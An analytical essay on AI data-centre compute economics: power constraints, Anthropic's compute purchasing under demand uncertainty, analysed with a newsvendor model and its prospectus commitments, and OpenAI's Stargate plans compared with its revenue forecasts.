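Lack of power has clearly delayed individual projects. AEP Ohio, a utility, paused all new data-centre connections because its grid couldn't take the load. A slowdown in the industry's total capacity is much harder to find. The IEA used satellite images to track data centres designed for AI and found that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months.

Growth in the computing power of new chips slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since, but 2023 was unusual because companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a gap between generations of Nvidia chips. So it isn't clear that the slowdown Epoch AI forecast in 2025 has begun.

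A widely quoted comparison makes the shortage sound worse than it is. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that demand for power from data centres is growing by 19% a year while the grid grows by 2%. But data centres use only a small part of the grid's power. If they use 5% of it, 19% growth adds about 1% to total demand, which a grid growing by 2% could supply if demand from other users didn't grow too quickly. However, the new demand is concentrated in a few places, and demand from other users is growing too. Rob Gramlich, who runs the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimates that data centres account for about half of the growth in US demand, with electric vehicles, heating and factories among the other causes.

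Researchers disagree about how much this will matter. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes that electricity is the tightest limit on US computing capacity. Ostrovsky thinks US supply will probably keep up, because companies that can afford the chips can afford to pay for power. The evidence so far favours Ostrovsky, but paying more won't shorten every queue, and easy sites will become scarcer as the industry grows. In the next year, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, may be a tighter limit than power. The IEA expects that shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

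A power shortage might also not show up in sales figures. Epoch AI's 30 GW figure includes every chip sold, so it would include the ones Nadella couldn't plug in. Epoch's separate database of data centres covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. If chip sales keep growing at the same rate while the capacity of working sites grows more slowly, that would be good evidence that companies are buying chips they can't power.

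## Anthropic's compute purchases and the growth it did not plan for

A company that orders data centres a year or more before they open also has to guess how much its customers will buy. Amodei calls this problem the "cone of uncertainty", and he explained it on 3 December 2025 at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and was heading for $8 billion to $10 billion. According to *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, a report in the newsletter Sources, he did not know whether revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the next year, but he already had to decide how much compute to have in 2027.

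Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little compute, and could go bankrupt if it bought too much. Amodei's rule was to buy an amount that the company could pay for "even in the 10th percentile" scenario, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. In that scenario, revenue is so low that he sees only a one-in-ten chance of doing worse. He added that profit margins determine how large a mistake a company can survive.

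### The trillion-dollar example

In February 2026 Amodei gave Patel a worked example. Anthropic had started the year with about $10 billion of annualised revenue. If that kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Anthropic could then order $1 trillion a year of compute starting at the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "no force on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy.

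The example is harsher than necessary because it sets the compute bill equal to revenue, leaving no margin. Later in the interview, Amodei described a hypothetical company that pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half of it to serve customers and earns $150 billion. At that ratio, a company with $1 trillion of revenue would spend about $667 billion on compute. The table shows the yearly balance in both cases, ignoring salaries and other costs.

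| What happens | Revenue at end of 2027 | Balance with $1 trillion of compute | Balance with $667 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth each year | $1,000 billion | $0 | +$333 billion |
| Revenue 20% lower | $800 billion | −$200 billion | +$133 billion |
| Fivefold growth each year | $250 billion | −$750 billion | −$417 billion |
| Tenfold growth, a year late | $100 billion | −$900 billion | −$567 billion |

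A company with a normal margin could survive a 20% shortfall in revenue. The shortfall would also be brief if growth continued, since revenue that grows tenfold a year rises from $800 billion to $1 trillion in five weeks. Slower growth or a year's delay, both of which Amodei mentioned, would ruin the company even with a normal margin. He concluded that Anthropic should buy enough compute to support hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue, not trillions. He said this would cover "pretty strong upside worlds", but not the full tenfold growth.

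### Patel's challenge

Patel thought this was hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecasts. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run an actual country of geniuses. People earn roughly $50 trillion a year in wages, so AI that could do most of their work would be worth far more than it cost. If existing companies were slow to use the AIs, the AIs could start their own companies or work on building better AI. He argued that someone who expected this in one to three years should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest.

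Amodei replied that the industry was already heading for what Patel described, with trillions of dollars of compute a year by 2028 or 2029. But he said no company could order $10 trillion of compute for mid-2027, because the world couldn't produce it. He also thought that revenue would lag behind the technology. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the geniuses might exist in one to two years, but the trillions in revenue might follow one, two or conceivably five years later. Medicine was his clearest example, because after an AI has invented a drug, people still have to manufacture it and get it approved. Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone. Even Claude Code, which a developer can set up almost at once, reaches big companies many months later than start-ups, because the big companies' lawyers and security staff have to approve it first.

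Patel called this kind of argument "cope", an excuse for things the models can't yet do. He argued that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee because it can read all of a company's documents in minutes.

Amodei also argued that if a company bought compute for a country of geniuses arriving in mid-2027, and it arrived in mid-2028, the company would go bankrupt while it waited. Patel answered that Amodei was buying like someone who thought trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei said that was not his view. Whether his purchases fit his forecasts depends on how confident a buyer should be in a level of demand before paying for the compute to meet it.

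### The newsvendor problem

Operations researchers have a standard model for this kind of decision. A newspaper seller buys papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Call the cost of being one paper short Cu (the lost profit) and the cost of having one too many Co (the wasted purchase price). Let F be the probability that demand turns out to be no higher than the number of papers bought. One more paper brings an expected gain of (1 − F) × Cu and an expected loss of F × Co. The seller should keep buying until the two are equal, which happens when:

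F = Cu / (Cu + Co)

In Amodei's round numbers, $50 billion of compute for serving customers supports $150 billion of revenue, so each dollar of compute brings in three dollars. Each dollar of compute the company is short costs it $2 of profit, and each unused dollar costs it $1. That makes F = 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds, so the company should buy enough to meet demand at the 67th percentile, even though it would then run short one year in three.

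Suppose that in December 2025 Amodei saw a 10% chance that the next year's revenue would be below $20 billion and a 10% chance that it would be above $50 billion, and that his forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 67th percentile would then be about $37 billion, and serving the customers behind that revenue would take $12.3 billion of compute. If Anthropic bought the same amount again for research, it would owe about $25 billion, more than the $20 billion it would earn in the 10th-percentile scenario. It would have to spend less on research or hold enough savings to cover the difference.

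The answer changes a good deal with the costs:

| Assumption | Cu | Co | Buy up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's round numbers | 2 | 1 | 67th percentile |
| Customers who leave also cost $2 of later profit | 4 | 1 | 80th |
| Research recovers half the value of spare compute | 2 | 0.5 | 80th |
| The company can fill a shortage later at twice the price | 1 | 1 | 50th |
| Competition halves the price customers pay | 0.5 | 1 | 33rd |
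| Each unneeded dollar adds $5 of expected loss from bankruptcy | 2 | 6 | 25th |

The bankruptcy row is the crudest, because the danger isn't proportional to the excess. Buying slightly too much gives a company a bad year, but buying far too much bankrupts it, so it loses its future profits as well. Amodei's rule handles this better by limiting purchases to what the company could still pay for in a bad year. Within that limit, the company buys what the newsvendor model recommends.

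Using spare compute for research makes overbuying less costly, though Amodei thinks this effect is limited. He told Patel that returns to research are logarithmic, so raising its budget from $50 billion to $70 billion gives only a 1.4-fold increase in scale, and each extra dollar is worth much less. If an extra dollar of research compute is worth exactly a dollar at $50 billion, it is worth 71 cents at $70 billion and 50 cents at $100 billion. Anthropic's later plans suggest that it values research compute more highly than this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) says the company's core business plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this has good reason to buy more compute. But Anthropic can also move compute from research to customers when demand is higher than expected, which reduces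 the harm from a shortage and weakens the case for buying more.

The model also helps answer Patel's challenge. On Amodei's round numbers, a company should buy extra compute only if the chance of needing it is more than one in three. If revenue lags the geniuses by at least a year, they would have to exist by the end of 2026 to pay for the $1 trillion of compute that would start at the end of 2027. Spreading Amodei's 90% evenly over ten years gives about an 18% chance of that, and the version that fits his two-year hunch gives 26%. Both are below one in three, too low to justify the purchase.

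If Patel is right that the AIs could earn money at once, they only have to exist by the end of 2027 for the purchase to pay off. The chance of that is between 35% and 47%, high enough to make buying the better choice in the model. The case for buying is stronger still if the AIs earn more than three dollars per dollar of compute, because at ten dollars a 10% chance would be enough. But the purchase would still bankrupt the company more often than not. Amodei can therefore defend his caution either by being right about diffusion or by refusing to gamble the company, so his modest purchases are not evidence that he privately doubts his dates.

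### Eighty-fold growth

Demand soon exceeded the plan. On 6 May 2026, at Anthropic's developer conference, Amodei said that the company had planned for anything from a little growth to tenfold growth in a year. *Dario Amodei on company growth* quotes him as saying that first-quarter growth in revenue and usage was 80-fold "if you were to annualize it". He blamed this growth for the company's "difficulties with compute".

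The word "annualize" matters a great deal, and the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, leaves it out, though the article itself doesn't. In June Amodei explained the arithmetic to Emily Chang of Bloomberg, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Revenue had slightly more than tripled in three months, and tripling four times in a row gives 81. To compare the plan with the outcome, both have to cover the same quarter:

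- Planned growth in one quarter, at most: 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.78 times
- Actual growth in one quarter: 80^(1/4) ≈ 2.99 times
- Actual ÷ planned: 2.99 / 1.78 ≈ 1.7

At the end of March, demand was therefore about 1.7 times the top of the plan. It would have reached eight times only if the same growth had lasted all year, which Amodei said was impossible. Revenue figures reported at the time give the same ratio. The Information reported that annualised revenue more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and Quiroz-Gutierrez put it at $30 billion by early May. Tenfold growth over the year from $10 billion would have given $17.8 billion at the end of March, and $30 billion is 1.7 times that.

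The error also looks smaller when measured in time. At a growth rate of tenfold a year, Anthropic's revenue would have tripled in 5.7 months. It tripled in three months, so the demand arrived less than three months early. Few companies can forecast a year ahead to within three months. At such growth rates, though, even a small error in timing leaves a large gap between capacity and demand.

Demand was probably higher than revenue, because a company can't sell capacity it doesn't have. The 1.7 is therefore best read as a minimum.

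It is also unclear how much growth Anthropic had bought compute for. In February, Amodei told Patel that its purchases would not cover the full tenfold growth. In May, VentureBeat quoted him as saying "we tried to plan very well" for tenfold growth. In June, he said Anthropic had planned for compute itself to grow tenfold, which was "what we expect". But he also spoke loosely of having three or four times as much compute in a year. If the company had bought enough for only fivefold growth, demand at the end of March was twice its capacity.

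Amodei told Chang that planning for 80-fold growth would have been irrational, because a company that did so and then grew tenfold would have eight times the compute it needed. That is true, but Anthropic needed only about 70% more capacity for serving customers to avoid the shortage in March. In his round numbers, the extra $12 billion of annualised revenue would have needed about $4 billion of compute a year, or $1 billion for the quarter. Anthropic could probably have afforded that, though that is easier to say in hindsight. A company that follows the newsvendor rule expects to run short in one year out of three, so one shortage does not show that the plan was bad.

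His public forecasts had also been too low. In December 2025 he mentioned $50 billion as the high figure for 2026, and in February he guessed that growth would slow "somewhat" that year. Anthropic booked $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

### Usage limits and Colossus 1

According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an AI company that runs out of compute can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer capacity elsewhere, probably at a higher price. Anthropic limited usage first. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that by April its paying customers were running into limits and outages. Some said on social media that they were cancelling their subscriptions, though not all their complaints were about capacity. Anthropic admitted that three bugs had affected Claude Code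 since early March and that its tests had missed them.

In the week of the conference, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, Musk's first AI data centre in Memphis. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the deal gave the company 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts within a month. Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for paying subscribers, and stopped reducing limits at peak hours on its Pro and Max plans.

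A month is fast for an industry in which a new site takes years, and it was possible because Musk's company had a finished data centre to spare. Amodei told Chang that "the market's liquid" and that a company with real demand can get its compute, though it "might just take a month or two". That was true in May 2026, but it depends on another company having bought more than it needs, so it would not work if every company waited until the last minute to rent.

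It isn't clear how much extra Anthropic paid for speed. One analyst expected the deal to bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, or $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt, which is in line with Amodei's usual price. Forkast reports a fee of about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or $15 billion a year. If that covers only the original 300 megawatts, Anthropic is paying $50 billion per gigawatt, at least three times the usual price. More likely, the fee covers additional capacity.

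Anthropic had also been signing longer contracts. In early April it signed a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for five gigawatts of capacity, and later that month it signed one with Amazon for up to five more. These deals helped little in the spring because most of the capacity did not exist yet.

### What the shortage cost

In its amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed how much it was spending on compute bought at short notice. The revenue and operating results in the table come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), with the first quarter found by subtraction. The compute figures for the second and third quarters come from the investment newsletter *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The first-quarter compute figure also uses the half-year ratio in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*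 (Zinner, 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | About 72 cents | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 2.4 times | 48 cents | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 1.5 times | 58 cents | −$0.6 billion |

Amodei had told Patel that an AI company makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it, because it buys compute in advance. This fits well with the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled on capacity Anthropic had mostly ordered earlier and the company made an operating profit. Amodei had said a profit was possible in 2026, two years ahead of the plan he had given investors, but over the first nine months Anthropic still had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion.

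In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its compute bill, and said that this cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It attributed the loss mainly to this and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Anthropic did not disclose the size of the premium, but if short-term compute cost 13% more than long-term compute, the premium alone would equal the whole operating loss. At 50% more, the premium would be about $1.7 billion, well above the roughly $1 billion that spare capacity would have cost in the first quarter.

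By then demand was also growing more slowly than planned. Revenue rose by 47% in a quarter, less than the 78% needed to grow tenfold in a year. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers who disliked some of the new Claude models, partly to competition from OpenAI, and perhaps to the season. Compute spending rose by 77% that quarter, so within six months Anthropic had gone from having too little compute to buying it faster than its revenue grew.

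Growth in individual quarters differed widely from the tenfold trend, but these swings largely cancelled out over the full year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12.3 times what it had been a year earlier, so the top of Anthropic's plan was only about 20% too low.

Its forecasts over a few months were even more accurate. For the second quarter, Anthropic had projected $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Revenue came in 6% higher and profit 74% higher. Profit was small relative to revenue, so a small error in the revenue forecast can cause a large percentage error in the profit forecast. Anthropic had also warned investors that later quarters might not be profitable, and the next one wasn't.

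### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The October prospectus and its amendments also list the company's commitments to its suppliers. Most of the terms below come from Zinner, and the updated Google figure comes from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
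| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the first three minimums "regardless of actual usage", though it pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Either side can cancel the SpaceX contracts, however. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. In the newsvendor model, a cancellable contract may raise the price of each unit but makes overbuying much cheaper, since Anthropic would pay for unwanted compute for months rather than years.

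Early press reports gave very different totals for the commitments, partly because Anthropic left the total blank in the October filing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, got its total by adding up the items disclosed at the time. A week later Anthropic put the total at $895.4 billion, and on 10 November at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly a quarter of the $895.4 billion, or $213.8 billion, was for arrangements that Anthropic or a supplier could end, or that depended on conditions such as the supplier getting a permit or a loan.

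Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it owes suppliers. Herrera and Kahn report that at the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It now owes suppliers more than $80 for each dollar that customers had promised. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave at little or no notice. Anthropic wrote that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash to pay its suppliers.

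The $900.9 billion total is less alarming when spread over time. $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The rest is due from 2031 to 2045. Readers can use these dates to check whether Anthropic has kept to Amodei's 10th-percentile rule.

Cape Fear Advisors projects that Anthropic's revenue over the same twelve months will be $81.7 billion if the slowdown continues and $193.6 billion if the company keeps growing at the third quarter's pace. The lower figure would cover the $70.7 billion and leave $11 billion for other costs. With no growth, revenue would be about $68 billion, which falls slightly short, but Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before its share sale. So for the coming year, Anthropic seems to have followed the rule comfortably.

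The later years are less certain. After September 2027, the commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If revenue never grew again, Anthropic would be short by about $163 billion over the whole period, which is more than its savings, even before paying salaries. It could reduce the gap by using its rights to cancel. But revenue of $117 billion a year is only 1.7 times the third quarter's level, and Anthropic would reach it in less than five months at that quarter's rate of growth. A company that has just grown twelvefold may well have less than a one in ten chance of going four years without growth.

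The commitments also match what Amodei told Patel in February about supporting hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. By his round numbers, $117 billion a year of compute supports about $176 billion a year of revenue. That is far less compute than Anthropic would need if the industry earned trillions before 2030 and Anthropic had a large share. But the company doesn't have to order all its compute for 2029 yet. If Amodei still expects trillions by then, Anthropic should sign many more contracts in 2027 and 2028, and outsiders can check whether it does.

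### When suppliers or investors fail

A contract for compute does not guarantee delivery. In November Anthropic added a warning that some suppliers depend on outside loans, and that capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if those loans became unavailable. In late October Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped funding companies whose only substantial revenue comes from AI data centres. He rents out competing capacity, so he has an interest in saying this. But if he is right, the conditional contracts are most at risk. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion after September 2027.

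SpaceX can cancel well before that. It can give notice on one of its two contracts as early as January 2027, in which case Anthropic would lose the capacity by early April. Anthropic probably depends heavily on SpaceX's compute. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was the unnamed customer that paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the third quarter, which is also the amount Anthropic spent on short-term compute.

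Amodei described fundraising to Chang as "the buffer against this cone of uncertainty", but some of that money could be delayed if sales are weak, which is when Anthropic would need it most. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets, and can defer the money if Anthropic misses them. Zinner notes that Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past. Amazon's promised $15 billion is less exposed to weak sales because it depends on milestones for delivering compute.

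Other deals spread the risk more widely. Epoch AI describes one in which investors lend $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips, which Anthropic then leases. The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, so they never lend far ahead of the equipment that secures the debt. If Anthropic has ordered too much and can't pay, Broadcom bears part of the loss, up to a fixed limit. These terms reduce the lenders' potential losses, but Anthropic still owes the rent.

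Anthropic addresses the forecasting problem most directly through a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips in data centres that partners build for it. It secures the buildings and power early, but waits to commit to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". Buildings and power take years, while chips have recently taken about six months, so Anthropic can forecast its chip needs later, with much better information. It also plans to use the new sites to replace its expensive short-term compute.

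Waiting to choose chips won't make next year's demand easy to predict. Cape Fear Advisors' faster path is 2.4 times its slower one, and the $50 billion that Amodei mentioned in December 2025 was 2.5 times the $20 billion. The range of forecasts is proportionally about as wide as it was a year ago, but the same percentage error now costs several times as much.

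## OpenAI's Stargate plan and the argument for overbuilding

Amodei tried to limit Anthropic's purchases to what the company could pay for in a bad year. Altman took a bigger risk at OpenAI. He called its infrastructure spending a "company scale bet" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, and said "We will find out" when asked, in effect, whether it was the right decision.

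### From an intention to a commitment

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate, a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in American data centres for OpenAI (*Announcing The Stargate Project*). They said the company would start investing $100 billion of this immediately, but they were still finalising their agreements and did not give the planned capacity in gigawatts.

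Eight months later, OpenAI (2025) wrote of "the full $500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment we announced in January". In January, it had announced only an intention to invest and had given no figure in gigawatts. OpenAI also expected to secure all of it by the end of 2025, "ahead of schedule". The original schedule was for investing the money, though, and a company can sign an agreement for a site long before anyone pays for the building. OpenAI was also now using the name Stargate, which had first referred to a company, for its "overarching AI infrastructure platform".

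The figures have kept changing since:

| Date | Figure | Period | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion | Four years | Intention |
| July 2025 | Up to 4.5 GW with Oracle, over $300 billion | Five years | Agreement with a maximum capacity but no published minimum |
| September 2025 | Nearly 7 GW, over $400 billion | Three years | Mixture of contracts, plans and options |
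| September 2025 | 1 GW of new capacity a week | No date | Aspiration |
| October and November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Called commitments, but not all binding |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | By 2030 | Spending plan given to investors |
| August 2026 | Campus in Ohio with 10 GW of new power infrastructure | 20 years | Signed lease |
| December 2026 | About $750 billion | To the end of the decade | Reported commitments |

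The least binding of these was Altman's goal of building a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, which he proposed in a blog post discussed in TechRadar's *Sam Altman's vision for AI is huge* (2025). He admitted that it would be extremely difficult. At Stargate's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $2.6 trillion a year, almost twice what OpenAI said it would spend over eight years.

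The $1.4 trillion is harder to classify because Altman did not publish a list of contracts, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of it OpenAI would owe if it changed its plans. He gave the figure, for roughly 30 GW of capacity, on the October 2025 livestream about automated research. According to SpaceDaily, it included $300 billion with Oracle and $500 billion for Stargate, but those items overlap because OpenAI had described the Oracle agreement as part of Stargate.

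In February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, as Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, reported. That looks like a cut of more than half, but the period was also about three years shorter. Suppose that spending under the November plan rose in a straight line from zero over eight years. The amount spent after t years would be:

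spent = $1.4 trillion × (t / 8)²

The end of 2030 was 5.15 years away, which gives about $580 billion. OpenAI may have cut nothing and only reported the early part of the same plan. It never published the yearly amounts, so this is hard to distinguish from a real cut.

The December figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). If the figure covers the same spending as the February plan, the total for this decade has risen by a quarter, and more of it is now under contract.

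### What has opened, starting with Abilene

Construction at the original Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had already begun when OpenAI announced the project. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips there in June 2025, and OpenAI was using them for training and inference by September. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*, a newsletter article from summer 2025, estimated that the site would draw 1.2 GW when finished in 2026.

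Abilene probably had less than 1.04 GW of computers in November 2026, since that was Epoch AI's figure for New Carlisle, the largest operating site. Abilene could still be on schedule. If the 1.2 GW covers the whole site, and cooling and other equipment add 40% to the power the computers need, a finished Abilene would have about 0.86 GW of computers.

The other sites are at earlier stages:

| Site | What OpenAI said | Latest position |
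|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW in 2026, possibly 600 MW more nearby | Operating since 2025, probably with less than 1.04 GW of computers |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Part of a group that "can deliver over 5.5 gigawatts" | Under construction in October 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Part of the same group | Under construction, with a large capacity projected for late 2028 |
| Wisconsin | Part of the same group | Oracle and Vantage named as developers in October 2025 |
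| Lordstown, Ohio | Operational in 2026 | Deadline at the end of December |
| Milam County, Texas | With Lordstown, up to 1.5 GW by March 2027 | Deadline in March 2027 |
| Southern Ohio campus | First 800 MW in 2028, construction until 2032 | Lease signed in August 2026 |

Several of the promises are about what a site "can" provide. The 5.5 GW group and the two SoftBank sites add up to more than 7 GW without the main Abilene site, but OpenAI's total for everything was "nearly 7 gigawatts". So some of the figures for individual sites must be upper limits that OpenAI didn't expect to reach within the plan.

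The Shackelford campus was well under construction while it still lacked permission for most of its power. Its power supplier, VoltaGrid, first got a permit for 709 MW of gas engines, less than half of what the campus needs. Texas then stopped approving such permits for two months. On 19 November, VoltaGrid received a new permit for 620 engines with 2,582 MW of capacity, as Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter. VoltaGrid still has to install the engines.

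Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100 chips in the fourth quarter of 2028, about 25 times what Musk's first Colossus site had in February 2025. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

The southern Ohio campus is nearly as large as the entire original plan. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is building it on the site of a former uranium plant, along with a $33 billion power station. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) gives the size as 8 GW, perhaps because the 10 GW figure refers to the power infrastructure. Only 0.8 GW is due in 2028, the last full year of the four-year plan that OpenAI and SoftBank announced in January 2025.

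That makes Stargate still hard to judge. Data centres take years to build, so most of the capacity was always going to arrive late in the four-year period. Almost half of that period has passed, and Abilene would provide only about an eighth of the 10 GW even at its planned size. Building 10 GW by January 2029 now depends on the sites in New Mexico, Shackelford and Wisconsin all opening on time.

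OpenAI may already be lowering its expectations for 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that the company was discussing whether to revise its expected capacity for that year because candidates who wanted to restrict data centres had won in the November 2026 US elections. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had said in her campaign that she would pause all data-centre permits. Three of the sites in the table are in Texas. OpenAI responded to local concerns with new "commitments" on energy, water and infrastructure costs, which added no capacity.

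### Revenue against the forecasts

In November 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion, and that this would grow to "hundreds of billions" by 2030. The 2025 forecast came true, but he made it only eight weeks before the end of the year. Around the same time, he said on a podcast that the company's plans were "a forward bet" that revenue would keep growing steeply, and hinted at $100 billion by 2027 (Fortune, 2025).

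| OpenAI's forecast or target | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Annualised revenue above $20 billion by the end of 2025 | Met |
| Annualised revenue of about $62 billion in late November 2026 | Missed, at about $50 billion |
| $100 billion by 2027 | Open |
| More than $280 billion in 2030 | Open |

*OpenAI is 'strongly positioned,' says Wedbush's Dan Ives* (Estrada, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI had missed its internal user target. The $62 billion figure was also internal. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reported that annualised revenue at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company expected.

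OpenAI expected revenue to grow roughly in line with the trend. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Two more months at that rate would have taken $50 billion to about $65 billion.

OpenAI's revenue did not collapse after a figure of $70 billion appeared in September. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that the figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's accounting method. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as a cost. On some such sales, OpenAI records only its own share. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's sales in the autumn were about the same as Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year.

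Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter at $13.5 billion. The Next Web reported an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. The adjusted figure presumably leaves out some costs, such as paying staff in shares. On either figure, OpenAI lost more than a dollar for each dollar of sales, while Anthropic lost about three cents.

Two months of flat revenue make little difference to the 2030 forecast. To get from $50 billion now to $280 billion for the whole of 2030, OpenAI's revenue has to grow by about 62% a year, much slower than in 2026, when it grew 2.5-fold in eleven months even with the pause. The $100 billion for 2027 is harder to reach. Revenue would have to double if Altman meant an annualised $100 billion by December 2027, or grow about 3.5-fold, assuming steady growth, if he meant $100 billion booked during the year.

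The bigger difficulty is paying for compute in the meantime. If revenue grows by 62% a year from December 2026, OpenAI will take in about $640 billion by the end of 2030. If all $750 billion of its commitments is still unpaid and falls due by then, revenue will fall about $110 billion short. That is slightly less than the $130 billion on OpenAI's balance sheet, but the same money also has to cover salaries and all other expenses. If revenue stays flat for a year before growth resumes, total revenue over the period drops to about $400 billion and the gap grows to about $350 billion.

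OpenAI could meet its 2030 revenue forecast and still need a lot of outside money before then. In December it was having trouble raising $20 billion, even after lowering both its target and its valuation. It also expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, more than it had planned.

### The argument for building ahead of demand

Altman argued in a post on X on 6 November 2025 that OpenAI had to start building before future demand arrived, because large computing projects take years (CIOL, 2025). He said demand already exceeded supply, so the company was limiting how much customers could use and delaying new features and models. He also expected much more demand to come from science, robotics, consumer devices and selling spare computing capacity to other firms.

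Altman concluded that having too little compute was a "more significant and more likely" risk for OpenAI than having too much. In the newsvendor model, a company may sensibly buy extra just because a shortage would cost it more than a surplus. Altman also thought a shortage was more likely. If that was still true after OpenAI spent $1.4 trillion, he was giving better than even odds that demand would exceed the compute this money bought, so in his view OpenAI wasn't overbuilding.

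The rationing he described is good evidence that OpenAI needed more compute in 2025, but weaker evidence about 2030. Demand also depends on price, and people will want more of a product if it is free or sold below cost. OpenAI's losses don't show that it serves customers at a loss, because they include spending on research and training, but many ChatGPT users pay nothing. The demand that matters for a data-centre lease comes from people who will pay enough to cover the rent.

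Altman admitted that the plan might fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) quotes him as writing, "But we of course could be wrong." He said the market, not the government, would deal with it if so, and wrote, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail." Few chief executives say publicly that their company should be allowed to fail. He gave no probability of failure, so his statement can't be scored as a forecast.

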